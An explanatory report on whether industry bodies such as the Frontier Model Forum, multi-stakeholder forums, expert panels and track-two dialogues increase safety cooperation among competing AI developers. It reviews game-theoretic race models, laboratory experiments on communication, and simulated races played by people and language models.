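# Do expert groups and multi-stakeholder forums increase cooperation among AI developers?

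## What counts as cooperation, and which bodies are meant to produce it

An AI developer is a company that builds artificial intelligence models. Frontier developers are the few that build the most capable ones, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies compete for customers, staff and computing power. They share an interest in safety because an accident with one company's model could hurt all of them, but a company that spends an extra month on testing may fall a month behind a rival. Since 2016, companies, academics and governments have created a number of bodies where competitors, or experts from rival countries, meet to discuss the risks. The hope is that developers who talk to each other will take more care than developers who don't. The evidence for this is hard to interpret because people use the word "cooperation" for very different things, from signing a letter to delaying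 a product, and because the companies that join such bodies may be the ones that already cared about safety.

### Four kinds of body

An industry body is an organisation whose members are competing companies. The main one in frontier AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded on July 26, 2023. Their joint announcement, *Frontier Model Forum* (Google, 2023), set out plans to identify best practices, support safety research and pass safety information between companies and governments. Amazon and Meta joined on May 20, 2024, as the Forum announced that day. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony that the Forum's executive director gave to a US House subcommittee in June 2026, listed the same six companies as members.

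Representatives of the members sit on the Frontier Model Forum's board and member fees fund its work, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. It does not lobby. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* records operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year, which is very little compared with its members' budgets. To join, a company needs a model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. A developer could therefore be some way behind the leaders and still qualify, so capability alone may not explain why the Forum has so few members.

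Other industry bodies have appeared or are planned. Nvidia, the chip maker, announced an Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 to develop and share tools for safety and cyber defence. More than 100 companies belong, including Microsoft, but Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) found no Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI on the list. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three companies are modelling their planned body on the organisation that oversees US brokers. It would therefore be a self-regulatory organisation, which is a body that an industry runs and pays for to set rules for its members and punish breaches. The companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

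In a multi-stakeholder forum, companies meet with civil society groups, academics and sometimes governments. The best-known AI example is the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM announced on September 28, 2016, according to the encyclopedia article *Partnership on AI*. The Partnership says its founders also include civil society organisations and academic institutions, though technology companies provided the original multi-year grants. It had grown to 128 partners in 16 countries by the end of 2024, according to its *Annual Report 24* (2025). Such a broad membership lets companies meet their critics, but it probably also makes the forum a poor place for a company to admit to a security flaw.

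An expert panel is a group of specialists who assess evidence and report on it but have no power over companies. The UN General Assembly created one in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. According to the Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026), the panel released an assessment for world leaders in 2026, around the time of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance in Geneva.

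Unofficial dialogues, which diplomats call track two, bring together scientists or former officials from rival countries who do not speak for their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in October 2023, when the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang gathered Chinese and Western researchers at Ditchley Park in England. Companies as such hold no seats there or on the UN panel, so either could affect what developers do only through governments, public opinion or the individual scientists who took part.

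### From joint statements to restraint

Cooperation can cost a company almost nothing or a great deal. Five levels cover most of the range:

1. **Joint statements.** Several parties put their names to the same words. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 committed many signatories to avoiding an arms race. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, cite them approvingly but concede that such commitments are "still abstract".
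2. **Shared information.** Companies tell each other things that they would normally keep to themselves, as the Forum's members agreed to do for threats and vulnerabilities in March 2025.
3. **Joint work.** Companies pool money or staff. The Forum's four founders and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023, a $12 million initiative. One of its grants supported a test of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. This is a fairly light form of joint work, since outside researchers do most of it.
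4. **Common practices.** Companies adopt the same rules for their own conduct. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI were among the signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024, as Besley (2024), in *Global AI tech companies agree to set of safety outcomes*, reported. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, meaning its rules for testing models for severe risks and for what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The Partnership on AI's guidance for model developers aims at the same level.
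5. **Costly restraint that others can verify.** A company gives up something valuable and lets outsiders confirm it. The clearest examples come from arms control: under a treaty of 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their intermediate-range missiles and admitted each other's inspectors.

At the fifth level, AI developers have so far only made proposals. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in development, also known as pacing, which gives safety work time to keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported his call for stronger safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, but supporting safeguards is not the same as agreeing to a joint slowdown. Developers have made more progress on outside checks. CNA's *US administration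 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that six companies that signed an accord with the Trump administration agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. An auditor could one day verify a slowdown if developers agreed to one.

The levels are ordered roughly by how much they demand of developers, but a body need not reach them in that order. The Forum's founders were funding joint research within months of the launch, while the agreement on confidential information took twenty months, so money seems to have been easier to share than confidential information.

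### Why competitors may take too little care

Askell and colleagues, all three at OpenAI when they wrote, start by noting that testing, research into side effects and delayed releases take money and time. If the first company to build a new kind of system wins most of the reward, the lost time matters more than the money. If one company then cuts its safety work to move faster, its chances of coming first rise and the others' chances fall, which gives them a reason to cut as well. Once they have all done so, their chances are about the same as before, but their products are riskier.

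AI developers face a collective action problem because all would gain if all cooperated, but each has reason not to. Here, a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, even if it competes as hard as it likes on everything else.

Drug companies also gain from being early, yet they do not race each other to the bottom. Askell and colleagues find the most plausible explanation to be that regulation, liability and informed buyers have raised minimum standards in older industries. They thought these forces were weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and often its maker can't either. Much of the possible harm falls on people who never bought the product, and in 2019 there was little law aimed at AI.

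All this holds only if being first is an advantage, and Askell and colleagues admit that it may not be. Companies that enter a market late can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think that late entrants often do better. Askell and colleagues analyze the more pessimistic cases.

How bad the problem is depends on the payoffs. In the tables below, two developers, A and B, can each be careful or rush. The first number in each cell is what the outcome is worth to A, and the second is what it is worth to B. The numbers are illustrative.

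*Prisoner's dilemma*

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the table, if B is careful, A gets 3 for being careful and 4 for rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 for being careful and 2 for rushing. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both rush and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful.

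*Assurance game*

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best by matching B, being careful if B is careful (4 against 3) and rushing if B rushes (2 against 1). Both outcomes are stable because neither company wants to change its choice alone. Two companies that each want to be careful can still end up rushing because neither is sure the other will be careful.

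In the assurance game, A's best choice depends on the probability *p* that A assigns to B being careful. A's expected payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* from being careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from rushing, so being careful is better when *p* is above one half. A conversation that raises A's estimate from 40% to 60% would be enough to change what A does.

The same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma gives 1 + 2*p* for being careful and 2 + 2*p* for rushing. Rushing is better by 1 at every value of *p*, so A rushes even if A is certain that B will be careful. Talk that changes only A's confidence in B therefore doesn't change A's choice. A penalty of more than 1 on rushing would make being careful the better choice for both.

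Nobody has established which payoff table describes real developers. Askell and colleagues leave open whether an AI race would produce a collective action problem. They also note that when the same players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, it can come to resemble an assurance game, because each can later punish the other for rushing. That gives some hope for bodies whose members deal with each other for years. If progress became very fast, though, there might be too few rounds left for punishment to matter.

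### What a meeting can change

Askell and colleagues use a general version of these tables to derive five factors that make cooperation more likely. Discussion improves some of these factors much more than others.

| Factor | Meaning | What a meeting can do |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the other to be careful | Raise it, or lower it |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both are careful | Correct beliefs about the gain; add a little through joint research |
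| Low exposure | A company loses little if it is careful alone | Correct exaggerated fears; rarely change the loss itself |
| Low advantage | A company gains little by rushing alone | Correct exaggerated hopes; rarely change the gain itself |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if both rush | Bring evidence of the danger |

In the model, companies act on what they believe the payoffs to be, so a meeting can change what they do by correcting a mistaken belief. If company A thinks an accident would ruin only the company responsible, evidence that it would ruin the whole industry lowers the value A puts on the outcome in which both companies rush. A meeting has no such effect if the companies' beliefs are already accurate, because it doesn't change what a company actually gains by overtaking its rivals. That gain depends on its customers and investors, the law and how close the competition is.

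Accurate information can also make cooperation less likely. A company may learn at a meeting that a rival is less careful than it had assumed, or is only weeks behind. Askell and colleagues expect close competitors to find cooperation harder, since each has more to gain by defecting. They warn that distrust, like trust, reinforces itself.

Their four strategies for improving matters each work on several factors at once:

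- *Promote accurate beliefs* about the risks and about what rivals want. This can build trust and show companies how much they stand to gain or lose together. Where companies think their interests clash more than they really do, it can also reduce the apparent exposure and advantage.
- *Collaborate on research and engineering problems.* A shared solution to a safety problem makes care cheaper, and that reduces the exposure of the careful company. Working together also tells each company what the others are doing.
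- *Open development to oversight*, for example by explaining release decisions or admitting outside visitors to a laboratory. This lets others check a company's claims, so trust no longer rests on its word. Askell and colleagues suggest opening up in small steps, so that neither side has much to gain by cheating at any one of them.
- *Reward high safety standards or punish low ones*, through praise and criticism, money, law, or privileges such as early access to new computing power. Done well, this would help with all five factors.

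A forum with no formal powers can attempt the first two and encourage the third. Rewards and punishments usually require someone with authority or money. In a footnote, Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects US nuclear plants on the industry's behalf, with a weaker programme in the chemical industry. They suggest the nuclear body may have done better because it has an agreement with a regulator that can impose real sanctions.

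The argument is entirely theoretical, and its authors point out where it is too simple. Care comes in degrees, a company may neglect safety without deciding to, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it is keeping a promise. That last problem is a good reason to treat verifiable restraint as a separate level, because a promise that nobody can check gives a sceptical rival little reason to raise its estimate of *p*.

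### What would show that a body made the difference

If the members of a body are more careful than other developers, the body may have made them so, or careful companies may have been more likely to join. Crediting the body with conduct its members would have shown anyway mistakes a selection effect for the body's influence.

The Frontier Model Forum's entry rules favor companies that already take care over safety. Under its *Membership* criteria, a company must already have published guidelines for evaluating and mitigating the risks of its models. It must show that it has safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release, and that it supports outside evaluations and research. It must also commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years. If a survey found more safety reviews inside the Forum than outside, the difference would therefore mostly reflect the entry rules,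 not an effect of membership.

A better test is to compare how much members changed after joining with how much similar companies that stayed out changed over the same period. Suppose members now follow eight of ten safety practices and outsiders follow four. If members followed seven before they joined and outsiders followed three at that time, both groups have gained one. The gap of four existed before the members joined, so there is no sign that the body added anything.

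Even then, something else may have happened at the same time. Amazon and Meta are the obvious cases to study because they joined the Forum ten months after its launch. But they joined on May 20, 2024, and the next day they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. If either company became more careful afterwards, the dates alone cannot separate the Forum's influence from the governments'. Companies outside the Forum, including Musk's xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the same commitments, which suggests that membership was not needed to persuade a company to sign. The American accord on auditors raises the same problem. Four of its six companies belong to the Forum, but the other two, Nvidia and SpaceX, accepted the same deadlines.

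Outside events can also prompt companies to form the body itself. Nvidia announced its alliance days after a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy told Tech.eu that the company wanted to "get ahead of the conversation" about new laws. If the members now share more security information, the incident and the prospect of legislation could explain both the sharing and the alliance.

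A simple comparison of members and outsiders can also understate the Frontier Model Forum's effect. The Forum publishes much of its work, and its *Publications* list included 18 issue briefs and five technical reports as of July 31, 2026. If outsiders follow the advice in them, the gap between members and outsiders shrinks because the Forum succeeded, but the comparison would count that as a failure.

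The Forum has six members, and there are perhaps a dozen comparable companies outside it, too few for statistics to settle much. The evidence often comes down to the order of events. In its annual report, the Forum claims "a key role in pioneering" safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first version of its own in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. The Forum's first brief on what such a framework should contain is dated November 8, 2024. Its publications therefore cannot have prompted the earliest frameworks, although private talks among its members might have. The publications may well have shaped later frameworks.

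## When talk can change what competing firms do

A forum of competitors consists mostly of talk, and nobody can force its members to keep the promises they make. In laboratory experiments, people cooperate much more after talking, even when nothing binds them to what they said, though in theory such promises should be worthless in a prisoner's dilemma. Whether companies would do the same depends on why talking makes people cooperate, and on what a company loses if a rival breaks its word.

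### Talk in the laboratory

Experimenters study collective action problems using games called social dilemmas. They let some groups of players talk and make non-binding promises, while other groups play in silence. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 35 years of these experiments and found that talking significantly increased cooperation.

Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 effect sizes and found an average effect of communication on cooperation of *d* = 1.01, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a *d* of 1 means that the average person who could talk cooperated more than about 84% of those who couldn't. Face-to-face discussion had a stronger effect (1.21) than written messages (0.46), so a body that only circulates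 documents may lose much of the benefit. The effect was also stronger in larger groups. Whether people talked before or during a repeated game made no clear difference.

Talk could increase cooperation by making strangers feel closer, by letting people make promises they would feel bad about breaking, or by letting them judge whether the other person is likely to cooperate. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) reports an experiment designed to separate these three effects. Communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and about 74% of that increase came from people recognising cooperative partners and acting accordingly. On this evidence, conversation does more to help cooperative people find each other than to change uncooperative people. A forum that worked the same way would help careful companies trust each other but would do little to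 change a careless one.

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) reports an experiment in which groups of eight drew on a shared resource that yielded less when everyone took too much. Some groups could talk, some could pay to fine members who overused the resource, and some could do both. Talk alone raised earnings considerably. Fines without talk did much worse because the cost of fining used up most of the gain. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines came close to the highest possible earnings. Few industry bodies have a system of fines chosen by their members.

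There are good reasons to doubt that companies would respond as strongly as these volunteers, many of them students playing for small sums. Keeping a promise in a laboratory costs a few dollars, while for an AI developer it could mean losing the lead in a huge market. Students also decide for themselves whether to keep their word, whereas an executive may leave or be overruled by his board, so a rival who correctly judges him to be sincere has learned little about what the company will do. Experimenters usually report accurately what the group did in each round, but companies have nobody to do this for them. One difference favors cooperation among companies, which deal with each other for years and have reputations to protect, while strangers in an experiment part after an hour or so.

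### When slowing down pays

If guilt and friendliness have little influence among companies, talk has to work through their interest in profit. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

In the model, each company chooses at every moment how fast to improve its technology, from a full stop (speed 0) to racing (speed 1). The safety threshold, which is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle so far, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. While it is above, a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits arrives with some probability per unit of time, called the hazard, *λ*. Only the leader's capability affects the hazard. If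 two companies are level and one stops alone, nobody is safer, because the hazard still depends on the other company.

Each company's profit grows with its own capability at rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. When both race, profits therefore grow at *α* − *β*. When both pace, moving at speed *g* along the threshold, profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but there is no risk. Let *r* be the rate at which companies discount future profits. For two companies starting level on the threshold with a constant hazard above it, the values of the two paths, as multiples of current annual profit, are

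- both pace forever: 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))
- both race forever: 1 / (*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*))

The hazard appears next to the discount rate because the risk of never receiving a profit lowers its value, as delay does. Pacing is at least as profitable when its denominator is no larger than the other, which simplifies to *λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). The right-hand side is the growth the companies give up by pacing.

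Suppose safety advances at half the companies' top speed, so *g* = 0.5, and *α* − *β* = 0.1 a year. The cutoff is then 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. With a discount rate of 0.15, if both companies believe the hazard is 0.02, roughly a 2% chance of disaster a year, racing is worth 14.3 times current profit and pacing 10 times. If new evidence convinces both that the hazard is 0.06, racing falls to 9.1 and pacing stays at 10, so both would rather pace. If the evidence raised their estimate only to 0.04, racing would still be worth more, at 11.1. A meeting can therefore double every participant's estimate of the hazard without changing what the companies do.

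This calculation compares two payoffs. It is not the full condition for an equilibrium, a situation in which neither company gains by changing course alone. As in the assurance game, both companies may prefer to pace together and still race. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not. Whatever its rival does, a company can secure at least the racing payoff by racing, so it has no reason to accept less.
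- Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and racing is not. Even against a rival that never slows down, a company with a small lead gains by staying on the threshold for a while, because the danger it avoids outweighs the growth it gives up.

The middle region has a width of (1 − *g*)*β*, so it is wider when a rival's progress hurts more. If *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.2, racing remains stable up to a hazard of 0.15, so the change of belief from 0.02 to 0.06 moves the example into this region. Mutual pacing becomes possible, but the companies still have to settle on it, and talk can help them do that.

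If one company slows down first, its rival may not follow. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a company with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never slows, so the leader goes back to racing. Slowing down first earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 from racing all along. The loss is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to deter a company that cares only about profit.

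An agreement that is worth making today may not be worth making after another year of racing, unless the companies have also become more afraid. Companies that are already well past the threshold must pause until safety catches up, and they are still exposed to the danger while they wait. In the example with a hazard of 0.06, two companies that are level would accept a pause of up to about eleven months, but both would rather keep racing if safety needed longer. At a hazard of 0.2, they would accept a pause of up to a little over five years.

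Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because it reduces the growth that the companies give up. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.7 in the example, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.05 to 0.03. Joint safety research could therefore encourage restraint even if it didn't change anyone's opinion of the danger. Real hazards probably grow as capability gets further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this by replacing the growing hazard with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same as it is under the growing one. The boundaries of the three regions stay the same.

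### What hidden models do to an agreement

The analysis so far has assumed that each company sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, a developer may use a new model internally for months before outsiders learn what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. They assume that until deployment, rivals can't see the capability and it brings neither profit nor risk.

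A longer lag makes cheating more valuable. Mutual pacing in the middle region depends on the threat that if one company races, the other will find out and race too. If the rival can't react until a lag of *L* has passed, the cheat builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* in that time. With *g* = 0.5 and a lag of six months, the lead is worth three months of full-speed progress. The rival can stop the lead from growing by racing too, but can't erase it.

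The table continues the example, with *α* = 0.3, *β* = 0.2, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.15.

| Hazard both believe in (per year) | Value of both pacing | Value of both racing | Stable if progress is visible at once | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | Racing only | None |
| 0.06 | 10 | 9.1 | Racing or pacing | About 1 year |
| 0.08 | 10 | 7.7 | Racing or pacing | About 3 years |
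| 0.16 | 10 | 4.8 | Pacing only | Any lag |

Fear and monitoring can substitute for each other. Closer rivalry makes monitoring more urgent. If *α* were 0.6 and *β* 0.5, the difference between them would still be 0.1, and the values of pacing together and racing together would not change. But the gain from cheating would be so much larger that, at a hazard of 0.06, pacing would survive only if the lag were under five months. When there is a lag, racing also remains stable at every level of hazard, so even very frightened companies could race if each expected the other to.

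Companies can therefore gain by letting outsiders see their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator, such as staff of the testing organisation METR, who would track a developer's internal progress. In their theoretical model, this helps because a rival would learn of a breach sooner. The rival would learn sooner only if the evaluator could pass on what it saw, or at least raise an alarm.

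### Why a pledge fails in another model

Gan (2026) concludes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. In the paper's model, three labs compete through a "takeoff period", from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

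Delay is useful because it gives safety research more time. Gan asks by how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before it is worth accepting. For the three labs as a group, the answer is the monthly discount rate *r*, since someone wins the prize whatever the common speed. A single lab demands far more:

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *κ* measures how much an early finish improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is *N* times the discount rate because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard its speed creates. The second is the gain from taking the prize from rivals. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the two terms are 0.75% and 7.5%. A lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month removes about 8.3% of the hazard, 33 times what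 the labs would require as a group.

A pledge therefore fails. If all three labs promised to keep to the pace that is best for them collectively, another month of delay at that pace would be worth 0.25% to the group, far less than 8.3%, so each lab would want to speed up again. In Gan's main scenario, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while labs under a binding common rule take 69 months with a 6% chance. If only one lab keeps to the slow pace, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one under the common rule.

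These figures are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. When Gan recalculates with a 25% chance of catastrophe, the single lab's requirement drops to 1.7% a month, which is still 6.9 times the group's. These choices affect the size of the temptation, but some temptation exists as long as finishing early helps to win customers.

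The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep to a slow pace chiefly because they can react to each other. Gan's labs each pick one research share and keep it for the whole period, so no lab can respond to a rival's breach. The result is similar if Fudenberg and Koh's companies lose the ability to react. Against a rival that kept pacing no matter what, a company that raced would gain (1 − *g*)*α* in growth and take on the hazard *λ*. A company would then do better by keeping its promise only if the hazard were above the upper cutoff, which is 0.15 in the example, rather than from 0.05. At a hazard of 0.06, each company keeps to the slow pace because it expects its rival to react.

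Other assumptions also contribute to the difference between the results. Fudenberg and Koh's companies face no risk while they stay on the threshold, whereas Gan's labs can reduce the danger but never eliminate it. Fudenberg and Koh model two companies and Gan models three. With the other inputs fixed, Gan's requirement rises from 5.0% for two labs to 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Each lab in Gan's model also adds its own share of the hazard, so restraint by one lab reduces the danger a little even if the others show none.

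Gan acknowledges that strategies that respond to rivals could change the results. The two models therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Unbacked promises fail in Gan's model, and also in Fudenberg and Koh's unless the danger is great. Gan's model leaves out promises that companies can check and respond to in time.

### Trust, and the cost of waiting to see

A company may also doubt whether its rival would ever stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this doubt. In the model, stopping is permanent, and the rival learns of it after a random delay. Each company is either willing to stop when that is in its interest or unwilling to stop at all. Trust is the probability that the rival is the willing type.

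If trust is low, everyone races until there is a disaster, because if one company stops, its rival probably won't follow. At a middle level of trust, two willing companies could stop together, but neither would stop first, and racing forever is also stable. A forum could help here just by getting both to stop on the same date. If trust is high, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Two willing companies may still race forever, but this becomes much less likely as trust grows. If the odds that the rival is willing are twice what the high level requires, the probability of racing forever is at most one in four.

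The greater the danger from racing, the less trust companies need to reach each level. In Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative case, disaster arrives after one period of racing on average. If news takes two periods on average, the middle level begins at a trust of about 9% and the high level at about 17%. These thresholds are low because continued racing would almost certainly end in disaster.

Better information can also do harm. Suppose trust is about 8% in the same example and two companies plan to stop together. If news that a company has stopped takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive, the plan holds, because waiting for proof means racing dangerously for a long time. If the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 periods, each company prefers to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped, so neither stops. A company benefits from stopping first only if the delay is below about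 0.56 periods. Companies that distrust each other might therefore do worse with mediocre monitoring than with a fixed date and no monitoring. However, this result comes from a model in which stops are permanent. In the model with adjustable speeds, a shorter delay helps.

### People and language models in a simulated race

None of these theories shows how people behave in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people recruited online play a simple race game in pairs, each as a technology company. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned 1.4 points more than safe development whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after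 each one. The player in front won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level, but a winner who had played unsafely could suffer a setback and lose everything. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Two players who were always safe could expect about 59 points each, with nine from an average race of nine rounds and 50 from the shared prize. Two who were always unsafe could expect about 61 points each at the 10% level, 27 at the 60% level and 7 at the 90% level. At the two higher levels, both players had much to gain from agreeing to play safe. But they had no way to talk, and unsafe play was common in all three groups.

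The results did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses. People did not play noticeably safer at 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In further analysis, the best predictor was the opponent's last move. For a player who had just played safe in a level race, the odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this pattern was weaker and depended on how the analysis handled the first round.

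These patterns came from looking through the data afterwards, and they don't prove that one player's move caused the next. The setback also hit only the player responsible, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when one company's accident ruins everyone. Still, players appeared to copy each other, as an assurance game requires, which is a reason to think that reliable news about a rival's care could matter. News that a rival was careless could spread carelessness in the same way. An experiment that let some pairs talk before the race would test the effect of forums much more directly. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend testing transparency, commitments and coordinated slowdowns.

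Researchers can run thousands of races cheaply by using language models in place of human players. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play the two-player race and compared them with the human data. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but its sequences of moves differed from those of the human players. The researchers also sorted all the races into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players, but only a few in most of the models.

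The models may not always have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time. They did not give the seven models this test, so it is unclear how many had the same trouble. Because results vary this much by model, a simulation in which language models cooperated after talking would be weak evidence that companies would do the same.

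### Where talk should work and where it should fail

Even when competitors understand each other perfectly, cooperation depends heavily on who is ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. When the two are almost level and fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, racing is the only stable outcome. When they fear catastrophe more, both may prefer a joint pause that only mistrust prevents, so diplomacy could help. In a more uneven race, however, the leader may want to pause while the state behind sees a chance to overtake. The state behind then gains from the leader's restraint and has no reason to return it. The same could happen between a leading developer and one that is catching up.

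Taken together, the models give a forum the following prospects.

| Situation | What to expect from talk |
|---|---|
| Companies see each other's progress quickly and believe the danger is above the lower cutoff | Talk can be enough, by settling that everyone will slow down and when |
| They believe the danger is that high, but progress stays hidden for long | Talk works only with monitoring, unless the danger is very great |
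| The danger is above the lower cutoff, but companies think it is below | Talk works if it corrects the belief by enough to cross the cutoff |
| The danger really is below the lower cutoff | Talk fails, because racing pays better even if everyone keeps their word |
| A rival would probably not stop whatever the others did | Talk fails, unless the rival can prove otherwise |
| A company that is behind gains from the leader's restraint | Talk fails, unless something else changes what the laggard gains |

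No one has measured the growth rates, the hazard or the speed of safety progress for real developers, so nobody can say with confidence which row describes them. Two of their leaders have described their own positions. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". If both meant what they said, their companies belong in the second row and lack a way to check on each other. But they gave up nothing by saying so, and a company that intended to race would also have had good reason to say the same.

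## Expert panels and agreement about the risk

In the pacing model, companies slow down only if they believe the danger is large enough, and real developers have no agreed estimate of it. A panel of experts can try to provide one, but it can affect companies' conduct only by changing what they, governments or funders believe. Experts have changed conduct this way before. In 1974 leading biologists persuaded their field to stop some experiments, and from 1989 industry engineers helped to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But both groups had the backing of someone with money or legal authority, which AI panels mostly lack.

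### How a report could change a decision

The experts collect evidence and judge either how dangerous a practice is or how feasible a safer one would be. If executives or officials trust the published judgement, they revise their beliefs and may decide that a precaution they considered a waste of money is worthwhile.

Suppose a safeguard costs a company *c* a year and lowers the yearly probability of an accident by *q*, and an accident would cost the company *L*. The safeguard pays for itself if *qL* is greater than *c*. As an illustration, if *L* is $5 billion and the company believes that *q* is 0.1 percentage points, the safeguard is worth $5 million a year. If it costs $20 million a year, the company will not adopt it. A report that triples the company's estimate of *q* raises the value to $15 million, still less than the cost. A report that describes an equally good safeguard costing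 $4 million a year changes the decision, even if the company's opinion of the danger stays the same. Information about safeguards can therefore change a company's decision when information about the danger is not enough.

Because the company counts only its own loss, a report proving that the accident would also cost other people $50 billion gives it no financial reason to act. The report does give a government a reason to step in, so a panel may influence companies mainly through governments.

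*Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (Haas, 1992) uses the term "epistemic community" for a network of people with recognised expertise in a field that matters for policy. Members also share values that motivate them to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project they want to advance. They gain influence when officials who don't understand a technical problem ask them for advice. Their interpretation of the problem may change what the officials think their country's interests are. If members then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their views become part of routine policymaking and can persist after the politicians who first asked for advice have left office.

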